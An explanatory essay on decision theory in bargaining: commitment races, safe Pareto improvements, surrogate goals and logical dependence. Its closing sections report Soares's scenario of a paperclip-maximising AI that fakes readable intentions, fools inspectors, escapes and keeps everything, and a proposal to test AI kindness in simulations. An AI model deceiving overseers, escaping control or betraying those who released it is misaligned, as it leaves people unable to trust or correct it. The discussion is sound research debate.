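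Dai also imagines a top tier of AI systems, built by unusually wise or lucky civilisations, that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. Kokotajlo compares this to a human elite ruling over the masses, which he thinks is typically not that bad. Dai thinks exploitation by AI systems could be much worse, because human exploiters need their victims alive and working, and can't make them so unhappy that they rebel. A superintelligent exploiter could instead demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to the exploiter and let that system take over.

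Kokotajlo is more optimistic than Dai, though he still considers the problem one of his top priorities. He notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. He also points out that bullying is worthwhile only if you expect to meet agents that give in. Most agents, human or artificial, will have acquired some defences through evolution, culture or training, and the more common those defences are, the less anyone gains by racing to commit first.

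Kokotajlo suggests a built-in test for being exploited as one defence. The agent weighs consequences as usual, but before it acts, it rules out any action that would amount to being exploited. A much cleverer opponent might find a deal that exploits the agent without triggering the test. He answers that the test can count any deal found in this way as exploitation. The agent could also improve the test over time, provided it applies the test to its own reasoning about changes. However, an oversensitive test would block good deals.

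He would combine the test with a delay. The agent would keep studying bargaining and cooperation in general, but avoid thinking in detail about what its adversaries might have committed to until it had adopted a good policy of its own.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objects that the test protects an agent only if would-be exploiters back down. They may reason that compromising would weaken their bargaining power, and adopt their own rule against compromising. Kokotajlo replied that an agent that never gives in may get hurt, but nobody can exploit it. DiGiovanni agreed but thought this was trivially true, and that the hard part is avoiding exploitation without losing too much to conflict.

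A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda argues that it may be irrational to commit to threatening an agent that you know will never give in, but that the threatener may have committed earlier, when it expected the agent to have a different policy.

The value of the test depends on how many opponents back down and on what happens when the rest don't. Suppose everyone you meet would demand 9 from someone who yields, and a fraction *t* of them would switch to 5 if they knew about your test. With the test you average 5*t*, and without it you get 1, so the test is worth having if *t* is above 20%. If each refusal led to a war that left you with −10, you would average 5*t* − 10(1 − *t*), and *t* would have to be above about 73%. An agent that followed Kokotajlo's advice to avoid thinking about its adversaries would have to estimate *t* without studying them closely.

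### Keeping the demands and making conflict cheaper

Two sides that can't agree on who should give way may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to clash. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

Suppose two countries are dividing 10 units, and they go to war if their demands add up to more than 10. Each wins half the time, the winner takes everything, and fighting does 4 units of damage to each side. War is therefore worth an average of 1 to each country. They now agree that if their demands clash, they will simulate the war and honour the result. The simulation does almost no damage, so a clash is worth an average of about 5 to each. They also agree to make the same demands they would have made if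 the war were real.

| Demands | Payoffs with a real war | Payoffs with a simulated war |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 2 and 8 | 2, 8 | 2, 8 |
| 5 and 8 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| 8 and 8 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |

Neither country does worse in any row. The countries don't have to agree on what division is fair or how likely their demands are to clash. If the demands would have clashed 30% of the time, each country gains 1.2 on average.

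Making sure that the demands stay the same is harder. Suppose a country faces a demand for 8. If the alternative is a real war, it does better to give in, because it keeps 2 instead of the 1 it would get from war. If the alternative is a simulated war, it does better to refuse and get 5. The other country would then get 5 instead of 8, so it would be better off without the simulation. It has a reason to take part only if the first country still gives in whenever it would have done so before. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition *participation independence*, meaning that a country makes the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part.

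A *surrogate goal* is a safe Pareto improvement designed to deflect threats. An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about a new goal than about the agent's original one. For example, a company could design its negotiating program to treat the deletion of a worthless file as slightly worse than the destruction of a factory. An extortionist would then do better to threaten the file, and if the program refused to pay, the factory would be unharmed. The extortionist also benefits if deleting a file takes fewer resources than blowing up a factory. But the program must give in to threats against the file as often as it would have to threats against the factory. Otherwise, the extortionist would threaten the factory instead.

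### What the theorems cover

In a 2022 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied players who send representatives to play a game for them and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. The players can tell their representatives to play a different game instead. The paper proves results about when the players can find a replacement that guarantees everyone at least as much as the original game. The proofs assume that representatives ignore clearly inferior moves and play games with the same structure in the same way.

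Oesterheld later pointed out a gap in the justification. Such a replacement makes the players better off than telling their representatives to play the original game, but this doesn't explain why a player should choose it over a third option, such as telling its representative to demand 9 whatever happens.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) consider players who do have probabilistic beliefs and who submit programs that can read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* first bargains as it would have without renegotiation. If the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, each program proposes outcomes that are better for both players, and they accept one if their proposals match.

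The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use a program of this kind, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. In a game of Chicken where each driver loses 10 in a crash and a lone swerver loses 1, two drivers who had both committed to going straight would lose at most 1 each. The fallback outcome a player must be willing to accept is no better for its opponent than conceding would be, so the offer doesn't reward the opponent for starting a clash. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé (2024) summarises the result as showing that agents who are transparent enough to each other have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures.

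This guarantee is valuable when conflict is worse than surrender. It has no value in the demand game, where a player who concedes all 10 gets 0, the same as in a clash.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterward. In one version, the players play a substitute game and translate its result into an outcome of the original game, much as the two countries do with their simulated war.

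### What the April 2026 agenda leaves open

DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorems assume that agents choose their commitments independently of each other. This leaves out the main feature of a commitment race, in which an agent tries to influence others by announcing its commitment first. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need this assumption, but it hasn't yet checked this claim precisely.

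The results also assume that players don't expect others to bargain harder against them for being willing to renegotiate. The argument is that you can withhold the better fallback from anyone who does. But an opponent who avoids learning details about you, for the reasons Soto gives, may respond to a cruder fact, such as whether you use safe Pareto improvements at all. One of the paper's algorithms also needs fixing because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

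To check that an opponent isn't demanding more because you agreed to take part, you need to know what it would have demanded if you had refused. Programs that read each other's code can verify this in the model, but it is unclear how real agents would do so. You could adopt a surrogate goal and delegate all the bargaining to a successor that has that goal, since others would then only have to verify the change of goal.

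Participation independence may not be strict enough either. Suppose an agent demands 6 whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 5 if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. The agent satisfies participation independence, yet the prospect of a less harmful conflict has still raised its demand. If the other side refuses, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. Researchers disagree about whether agents must meet a stricter condition that rules this out.

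The two sides may also disagree about which improvement to choose. Two countries that have agreed to avoid a real war could simulate it, toss a coin, or divide the savings in some other way, and each will prefer the method that favours it. DiGiovanni and colleagues handle this by letting players offer a whole set of outcomes, but their solution holds only under their assumptions about beliefs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a later post on why agents might opt out altogether, for example to signal aggressiveness.

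DiGiovanni would leave the choice of bargaining strategy mostly to future AI systems that are better at it, and concentrate on ensuring that safe Pareto improvements are in place before it is too late. An agent that makes its demands before adopting a surrogate goal may set them too high, because it expects any threats against it to be harmless. Surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, but an agent racing to commit first may already have committed to a demand before it adopts one.

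## Whether the question reduces to logical dependence

PrudentBot's DefectBot check, Yudkowsky's refusal probabilities and Kokotajlo's built-in test look like separate rules about exploitation, but an agent may not need any of them. On the reductive view, it only has to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. It must count every way in which other agents' choices depend on that policy, including how those agents came to be what they are. In symbols, the value of a policy π is

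V(π) = Σ over *c* of P(*c*; π) × *u*(π, *c*(π))

where *c* runs over the counterparts the agent might meet. P(*c*; π) is the chance of meeting *c* if the agent's policy is π, *c*(π) is what *c* then does, and *u* is the agent's payoff. An opponent who reads the policy and reacts to it changes *c*(π). A designer who decides what kind of opponent to build changes P(*c*; π).

Nate Soares stated most of this view in 2022. He wrote that when followers of a logical decision theory cooperate, they do so to maximise their payoff, not because they like cooperating. They also allow for the possibility that the world they are already in depends on what they will later do. His earlier paper with Fallenstein contains the view's two ingredients, choosing whole policies and counting logical effects as well as causal ones. But Soares and Fallenstein did not claim that these settle bargaining, and they were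 unhappy with the result of the demand game.

CooperateBot is an easy case because your policy changes neither what it does nor how likely you are to meet it, so you should defect and take 5 instead of 3. Soares adds that you should cooperate if most of the players you might meet punish those who exploit CooperateBots, as the sample entry in the source-code tournament does, but he doubts that many real agents would punish this.

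### Accidental and deliberate 9-bots

Suppose a copying error turns a program that names 5 into a 9-bot, which names 9 whatever you do. Refusing won't make such errors any rarer, so you should name 1. Now suppose someone built the 9-bot because they expected you to yield. It doesn't react to you either, but it exists because of your policy. If your policy had been to refuse, the designer would have sent an agent that names 5, and you would have got 5.

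You often can't tell which kind you are facing. Suppose a fraction *a* of your potential opponents are accidental 9-bots, and designers send the rest. Each designer predicts your policy, and sends a 9-bot if you yield and an agent that names 5 if you refuse. Yielding gets you 1 every time, and refusing gets you 5(1 − *a*) on average. You should therefore refuse if *a* is below 80%. (Kokotajlo's test has the same break-even point, because it also gives up a sure 1 for a chance of 5.)

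Designers can also predict wrongly. If each is right with probability *q*, refusing is better when

*a* < (9*q* − 5) / (9*q* − 4)

| Designers' accuracy | Refuse if accidental 9-bots make up less than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 5/9 (about 56%) or lower | Never refuse |

Yudkowsky's method of refusing at random does better than refusing every time. If designers predict perfectly and care about their average payoff, you can accept a demand for 9 with a probability just under 5/9 and they will still send agents that ask for 5. You then get 5 from each of those agents and an average of about 0.56 from each accidental 9-bot. This beats always yielding as long as accidental 9-bots are less than about 90% of your potential opponents.

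The fraction *a* is easy to misjudge from experience. Suppose it is one half, and you refuse every demand for 9 over 100 encounters. You get nothing from the 50 accidental 9-bots and 5 from each of the other 50 opponents, for a total of 250. Every 9-bot you meet is an accident, because the designers have stopped sending them. Judging from your records, you would therefore seem to lose 1 each time you refuse and gain nothing by it. But if you start yielding, the designers will send 9-bots again, and you will get only 100 in total from the next 100 encounters.

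The 9-bots in Davis's fable are somewhere between accident and design, because nobody built them but they spread when yielders gave in to them. If you alone refuse, you lose 1 in each meeting with a 9-bot and hardly slow their spread. But if the other yielders' choices depend on yours, refusing might stop the spread, because a few 9-bots can't spread once refusers exceed four ninths of the population. So whether you should refuse depends on how many of the others' choices count as depending on yours.

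### What counts as dependence

Two blackmail cases from Soares and Fallenstein show how an agent can treat too much or too little as depending on its choice. In the first, an agent thinks it has a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a letter from her. She sends the letter if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The letter explains all this.

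A follower of evidential decision theory pays, because agents that receive the letter and pay never have a scandal. But paying does nothing to prevent one, so the agent has mistaken a correlation for something it can affect. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

The second case is a variant of the computer-virus blackmail, in which the researcher releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. He now works from a copy of the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself to refuse before he decides. An agent that follows causal decision theory does not rewrite itself, because nothing it does now can affect the old code that the researcher is studying. It expects him to release the virus anyway, and paying would then cost less than the damage. An agent that follows logical decision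 theory recognises that the old code runs the same reasoning and will reach the same conclusion. It resolves to refuse, and the researcher predicts this and does not release the virus.

The logical approach gives the best answer in both cases, but nobody has a satisfactory general account of what "would" happen if an algorithm gave a different output. Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based version looks for proofs of statements such as "if this program chooses Medium, it gets 3". Suppose a program always chooses Low in a game where the payoffs for High, Medium and Low are 3, 2 and 1. The program provably never chooses Medium, and a false statement implies anything, so there is a proof that if it chooses Medium, it gets 3. The method can then recommend Medium on the basis of a payoff of 3, although Medium gives only 2.

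An agent that applies the method to its own choices avoids this mistake. If it found a proof that it would not choose some policy, it would choose that policy, so no such proof can exist if the proof system is consistent. A bargainer can therefore use the method to work out what would follow from its own refusal, which is what it needs to know. But the proofs may not exist if chance is involved, or if its opponents are also searching for proofs about what it will do.

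*How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* raises a related problem about how far the effects of a choice extend. If you imagine yourself defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma, you should imagine your exact clones defecting too. Should you also imagine that everyone who follows your decision theory defects, or even that early humans defected on each other and died out? Most real counterparts are neither exact copies nor complete strangers, which are the cases most examples cover.

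Much of bargaining doesn't require an answer to this question. Anthony DiGiovanni pointed out in 2023 that a follower of causal decision theory can submit a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates conditionally, because reading code is an ordinary causal process. You can also observe whether people make fewer greedy demands of those known to refuse them. The lack of a theory of logical dependence matters most with counterparts who haven't observed you but may reason as you do.

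### When dependence runs both ways

The person who names 9 to a powerful predictor is hard to classify. Slepnev, who devised the game, listed it among the open problems in decision theory, writing as cousin_it (2010) in the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT*. Vladimir Nesov replied that there was nothing to explain, because the setup makes the weaker player a "$9 rock". Gary Drescher objected to the same reply in a closely related puzzle. He agreed that the weaker player's choice doesn't depend on the agent's in the sense that updateless decision theory uses, but said this was no reason to think that the theory uses the right sense of dependence.

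In 2023, Wei Dai argued that the weaker player is not a rock, because it names 9 only after reasoning that the agent will yield. The obvious remedy is for the agent to stop adapting to facts it works out by calculation, just as an updateless agent doesn't adapt to facts it observes. Dai considers it an open problem how to do this without causing other difficulties.

On Dai's account, each player's number depends on the other's way of choosing. The formula for V(π) doesn't determine which of them should adapt. If each treats the other's number as a response to its own policy, both name 9 and get nothing. They both name 1 and leave 8 units unclaimed if each instead treats the other as fixed on 9. The same problem drives commitment races.

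A reader of Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) replied that no decision theory could be best against every opponent. In Chicken, any sensible theory swerves for a rock that always goes straight. Two followers of the same theory in identical positions should get the same average payoff, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, so the rock does better against a follower than another follower would.

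The reader was working on learning agents that start by trying for the best outcome they can imagine and gradually lower their demands until the demands are compatible. In a simple version of the demand game, two such agents that start at 10 and lower their demands at the same speed get 5 each. If one lowers its demand twice as fast, it gets about 3.3 and the other gets about 6.7. The speed depends partly on the agent's prior, which the reader considers subjective. Dai said he would find an arbitrary choice of prior unsatisfying. A dependence on priors would at least explain why two capable agents might disagree about who should give way.

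### A few causal reasoners among many cooperators

Dai's "2TDT-1CDT" puzzle began as a contest between two programs using timeless decision theory and one using causal decision theory, but it also works in a population. Suppose that most members follow a logical decision theory and a few follow causal decision theory. They meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and nobody can tell which kind of opponent they are facing. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a version with 99 logical reasoners and one causal reasoner.

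The logical reasoners' choices depend on each other, so they all cooperate or all defect. Each of the 99 averages about 2.97 (3 × 98/99) if they cooperate and gets 1 if they defect, so they cooperate. The causal reasoner defects and gets 5 every time.

In a large population where a fraction *x* are causal reasoners, the averages are

logical reasoner: 3(1 − *x*)

causal reasoner: 5(1 − *x*) + *x* = 5 − 4*x*

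| Share of causal reasoners | Logical reasoner's average | Causal reasoner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 |
| One third | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Just under two thirds | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Above two thirds | 1 | 1 |

The logical reasoners keep cooperating until the share of causal reasoners reaches two thirds, because until then cooperating gets them more than 1. If the more successful type leaves more descendants, causal reasoners spread until the logical reasoners stop cooperating. Everyone then gets 1, whereas everyone in a population of only logical reasoners would get 3.

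Another reader of Dai's post thought this was no special problem for logical decision theory, because anyone benefits when others wrongly believe their choices are linked to that person's. Dai's answer to this kind of objection was that nobody in the population has a false belief, since everyone can know exactly how many causal reasoners there are without being able to tell who they are.

A better reply is that the causal reasoner profits mainly because it differs from the other agents, rather than because of its decision theory. A DefectBot, which always defects, would do just as well. A logical reasoner that knew its choice was independent of everyone else's would also defect. The advantage would disappear if the programs could read each other's code, since PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with other PrudentBots and defects against DefectBot.

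But the causal reasoner would do worse by becoming an ordinary logical reasoner, because its choice would then be linked to the majority's and it would get about 3 instead of 5. Dai adds that it should avoid delegating its decisions to an AI system that reasons logically, and he wonders how we can be sure that we aren't in the causal reasoner's position. The puzzle undermines the claim that every agent would benefit from having its choice linked to others', but not the weaker reductive claim, which is advice to an agent whose choice is already linked.

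### A three-player dilemma with readable code

In a puzzle posted to the same forum in 2011, cooperators become a smaller share of the population even though they can read everyone's code. Someone repeatedly draws three agents from a large population and removes them. Each agent privately chooses either to cooperate, which gives the other two agents 3 children each, or to defect, which gives itself 2 children. The children join the population and play as their parents did. Each agent wants as many children as possible and doesn't care about its later descendants.

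Suppose a population consists of DefectBots and timeless agents, who follow Yudkowsky's early logical theory. Two timeless agents who meet a DefectBot will cooperate, because each gets 3 children from the other instead of the 2 it would get if both defected. The DefectBot gets 3 from each of them and 2 from its own defection, for a total of 8, whereas when three timeless agents meet, each gets only 6.

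If *p* is the share of timeless agents, the average numbers of children are

timeless agent: 2 + 2*p* + 2*p*²

DefectBot: 2 + 6*p*²

The two average payoffs are equal when *p* is one half, so the population settles at half timeless agents and half DefectBots, and everyone averages 3.5. If defecting instead gives a player 200 children and cooperating gives each of the other players 201, DefectBots outnumber timeless agents by 100 to 1. A program that cooperates only when all three players are copies of itself does better than both and takes over the population.

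The puzzle's author confirmed a reader's explanation that the timeless agents were trying to have as many children as possible, while the puzzle judged them by their share of the population. If they had cared about all their descendants, they would have refused to cooperate whenever a DefectBot was present. They would then average 2 + 4*p*² children and the DefectBots only 2, so the DefectBots would dwindle. With *p* at one half, each timeless agent would have 3 children on average instead of 3.5, but that average would rise towards 6 as the DefectBots disappeared.

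Another reader showed that this explanation was incomplete. An agent that cares only about its own children still does better if it is drawn alongside fewer DefectBots, and the number of DefectBots depends on the policy that earlier timeless agents followed. The original solution counts the policy's effect on the other players' moves in the formula for V(π), but leaves out its effect on who those players are. The author accepted that the simple calculation was not enough, though it remained unclear whether the first generation would follow the long-sighted policy, since it gains nothing from a better population later.

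### Whether bargainers are closely enough linked

Cooperating with a copy is the strongest case for logical dependence, and the demand game has a similar solution. Two exact copies must name the same number, so their best choice is 5. This leaves open how similar to a copy the other side has to be for the same reasoning to apply.

Suppose the other player names the same number as you with probability *m*, and otherwise reads your policy and plays a best response. Naming 5 gets you 5 either way. Naming 9 gets you 9 when the other player yields and nothing when it also names 9, for an average of 9(1 − *m*). Naming 5 is better on average if *m* is above 4/9 (about 44%). If two bargainers each think *m* is 30%, both name 9 and get nothing.

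DiGiovanni doubts that advanced AI systems would generally be linked closely enough to agree on demands. He is arguing against the idea that they can solve bargaining by committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. This policy works if nearly all of them adopt it, or if those who don't will adapt to those who do. But an agent can't simply assume that others will adapt to it when it avoids adapting to them. Its own choice to be fair would therefore have to give it reason to expect that they will be fair too.

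Sharing a decision theory isn't enough to make two agents' choices logically dependent. They can agree that logical dependence matters but model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. The best way to reason about bargaining also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories may learn different methods. And an agent that expects its counterpart to concede has an incentive to make its own reasoning less like the counterpart's.

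One reader replied that an agent can have other reasons to make moderate demands. It might read its opponent's code and see that the opponent would refuse a high demand, or it might have learned that most agents accept only roughly fair splits. DiGiovanni agreed that both were possible. But an agent that commits to a high demand can hope that others will read *its* code and adapt, and some opponents may already be committed to high demands.

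His argument is persuasive against the claim that capable agents will always avoid conflict. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and he doesn't claim that most will make greedy demands. An agent has a reason to make fair demands even when its choice isn't linked to anyone else's, because fair demands are compatible with more opponents' demands than greedy ones are.

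### Counterparts with nothing to offer

If dependence is an agent's only reason to be generous, it has no reason to be generous to those who can't make their behaviour depend on its own. In 2022, Soares discussed an AI system that wants only to make paperclips. Some people had suggested that it would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies because it followed a logical decision theory. Soares thinks this confuses a method for getting more paperclips with a friendly disposition.

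In his example, you control whether to release the system, and hope that it will repay you with half the universe. Let *r*₁ be the chance that you release it if it is going to repay you, and *r*₀ the chance that you release it if it isn't. If it repays you, it keeps half the universe. It therefore gains by repaying only if

*r*₁ / 2 > *r*₀

The system does better by repaying you only if you are more than twice as likely to release a system that will repay you as one that won't. If you can't tell them apart, the two chances are equal and the system does better by keeping everything. You might think there is a 50% chance that it will repay you and release it because a quarter of the universe, on average, is better than nothing. You are then playing CooperateBot, since you would have released a traitor on the same reasoning.

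The system has an incentive to make its intentions readable if you can check them, but also to make them only *look* readable. Soares thinks that anyone who could reliably tell the difference could probably build a system that shared their goals. He also expects a superintelligent system to escape without needing anyone's permission.

The system has more reason to repay you if you ask for less. Giving up a share *s* is worthwhile only if *r*₁(1 − *s*) is greater than *r*₀, so even a slight ability to detect traitors would justify giving up a very small share. But Soares thinks the system could become so confident that you failed to detect its intentions that it would withhold even a single star system, or about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. That confidence takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses. He thinks a superintelligence could get this evidence by studying how people think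 and observing that you had looked in the wrong place.

Philosophers have questioned the standard of success behind such arguments. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), describes the view that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, which favours refusing blackmail and cooperating with a twin. Someone who judges each act by what it causes can reject that standard. But rejecting it wouldn't help you, the weaker party, because once the system is free, repaying you only causes it a loss. An agent could still be generous because it cared about you, but its payoffs would then include that concern.

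### Sparing the weak in case it is a test

Some people hope that strong agents will spare weak ones because they might meet someone stronger themselves. In one version, each agent treats those below it as it hopes those above will treat it. This can work if stronger agents check how an agent treated weaker ones and respond accordingly. But an agent that knows it is the strongest has no one to fear, so it can exploit the second strongest. The second strongest then gains nothing from sparing the third, and the same reasoning applies to each agent below.

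*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes preventing this by ensuring that no agent can be certain it is the strongest. A powerful civilisation simulates worlds in which even the apparent facts of mathematics and logic hide the existence of the outside world. An agent in such a world comes to believe it has absolute power, and the simulators watch how it treats weaker agents. If it spares some resources for them, the simulators introduce themselves and give it more resources in the real world. The simulators hope that their own powerful adversaries will spare them for fear of being in a similar test.

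The proposal is meant to avoid Soares's objection to simpler schemes. Suppose humans promise to run many simulations of a paperclip maximiser and to give it a total of 1% of the universe if it hands over half. Handing over half would leave it with 51% of the universe in paperclips, while keeping everything would give it 100% and prevent the humans from ever running the simulations. Soares also thinks the system could tell when it was in the real world, for example because no simulation could contain as much computing power. A simulation that altered the apparent facts of logic might remove this certainty.

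The proposal's author expects the system to consider a test only a very remote possibility, but thinks that this could still justify spending 0.0000001% of the universe, or one part in a billion, on kindness. To see what this requires, let *t* be the chance of a test that rewards kindness, *t*′ the chance of an equally generous test that rewards something incompatible with kindness, *R* the reward, and *s* the cost of being kind. Kindness is worthwhile if

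(*t* − *t*′) × *R* > *s*

If the reward is as large as everything the system already controls, *t* must exceed *t*′ by more than one in a billion. The difficulty is *t*′. Soares asks why simulators would reward a system for being nice rather than for pursuing its own goals skillfully or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. A reader of the proposal asked how the system would know to be kind to humans and not to octopuses or rocks.

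The author answered that it could be kind to every weaker agent, because there is room for all of them among some 10²² stars. The reader thought this worked only with a fairly narrow definition of an agent, and that beings from a world with different logic might not share that definition. Another reader doubted that a civilisation with no dangerous adversaries would bother to run such tests, or that anyone could deceive every part of a superintelligent mind.

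The proposal is consistent with the reductive claim, since kindness benefits the agent only because the reward depends on it. It could give a strong agent a reason to spare weak ones when it gives up almost nothing by doing so, but nobody has shown that *t* is greater than *t*′. It protects weak agents much less when sparing them requires a larger sacrifice. An agent that spares CooperateBot in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives up 2 points, so a net chance of one in a billion would justify this only if the reward were more than 2 billion points. An agent that gave up 2 points for such a remote prize would be easy to exploit, because anyone could promise it a larger one.
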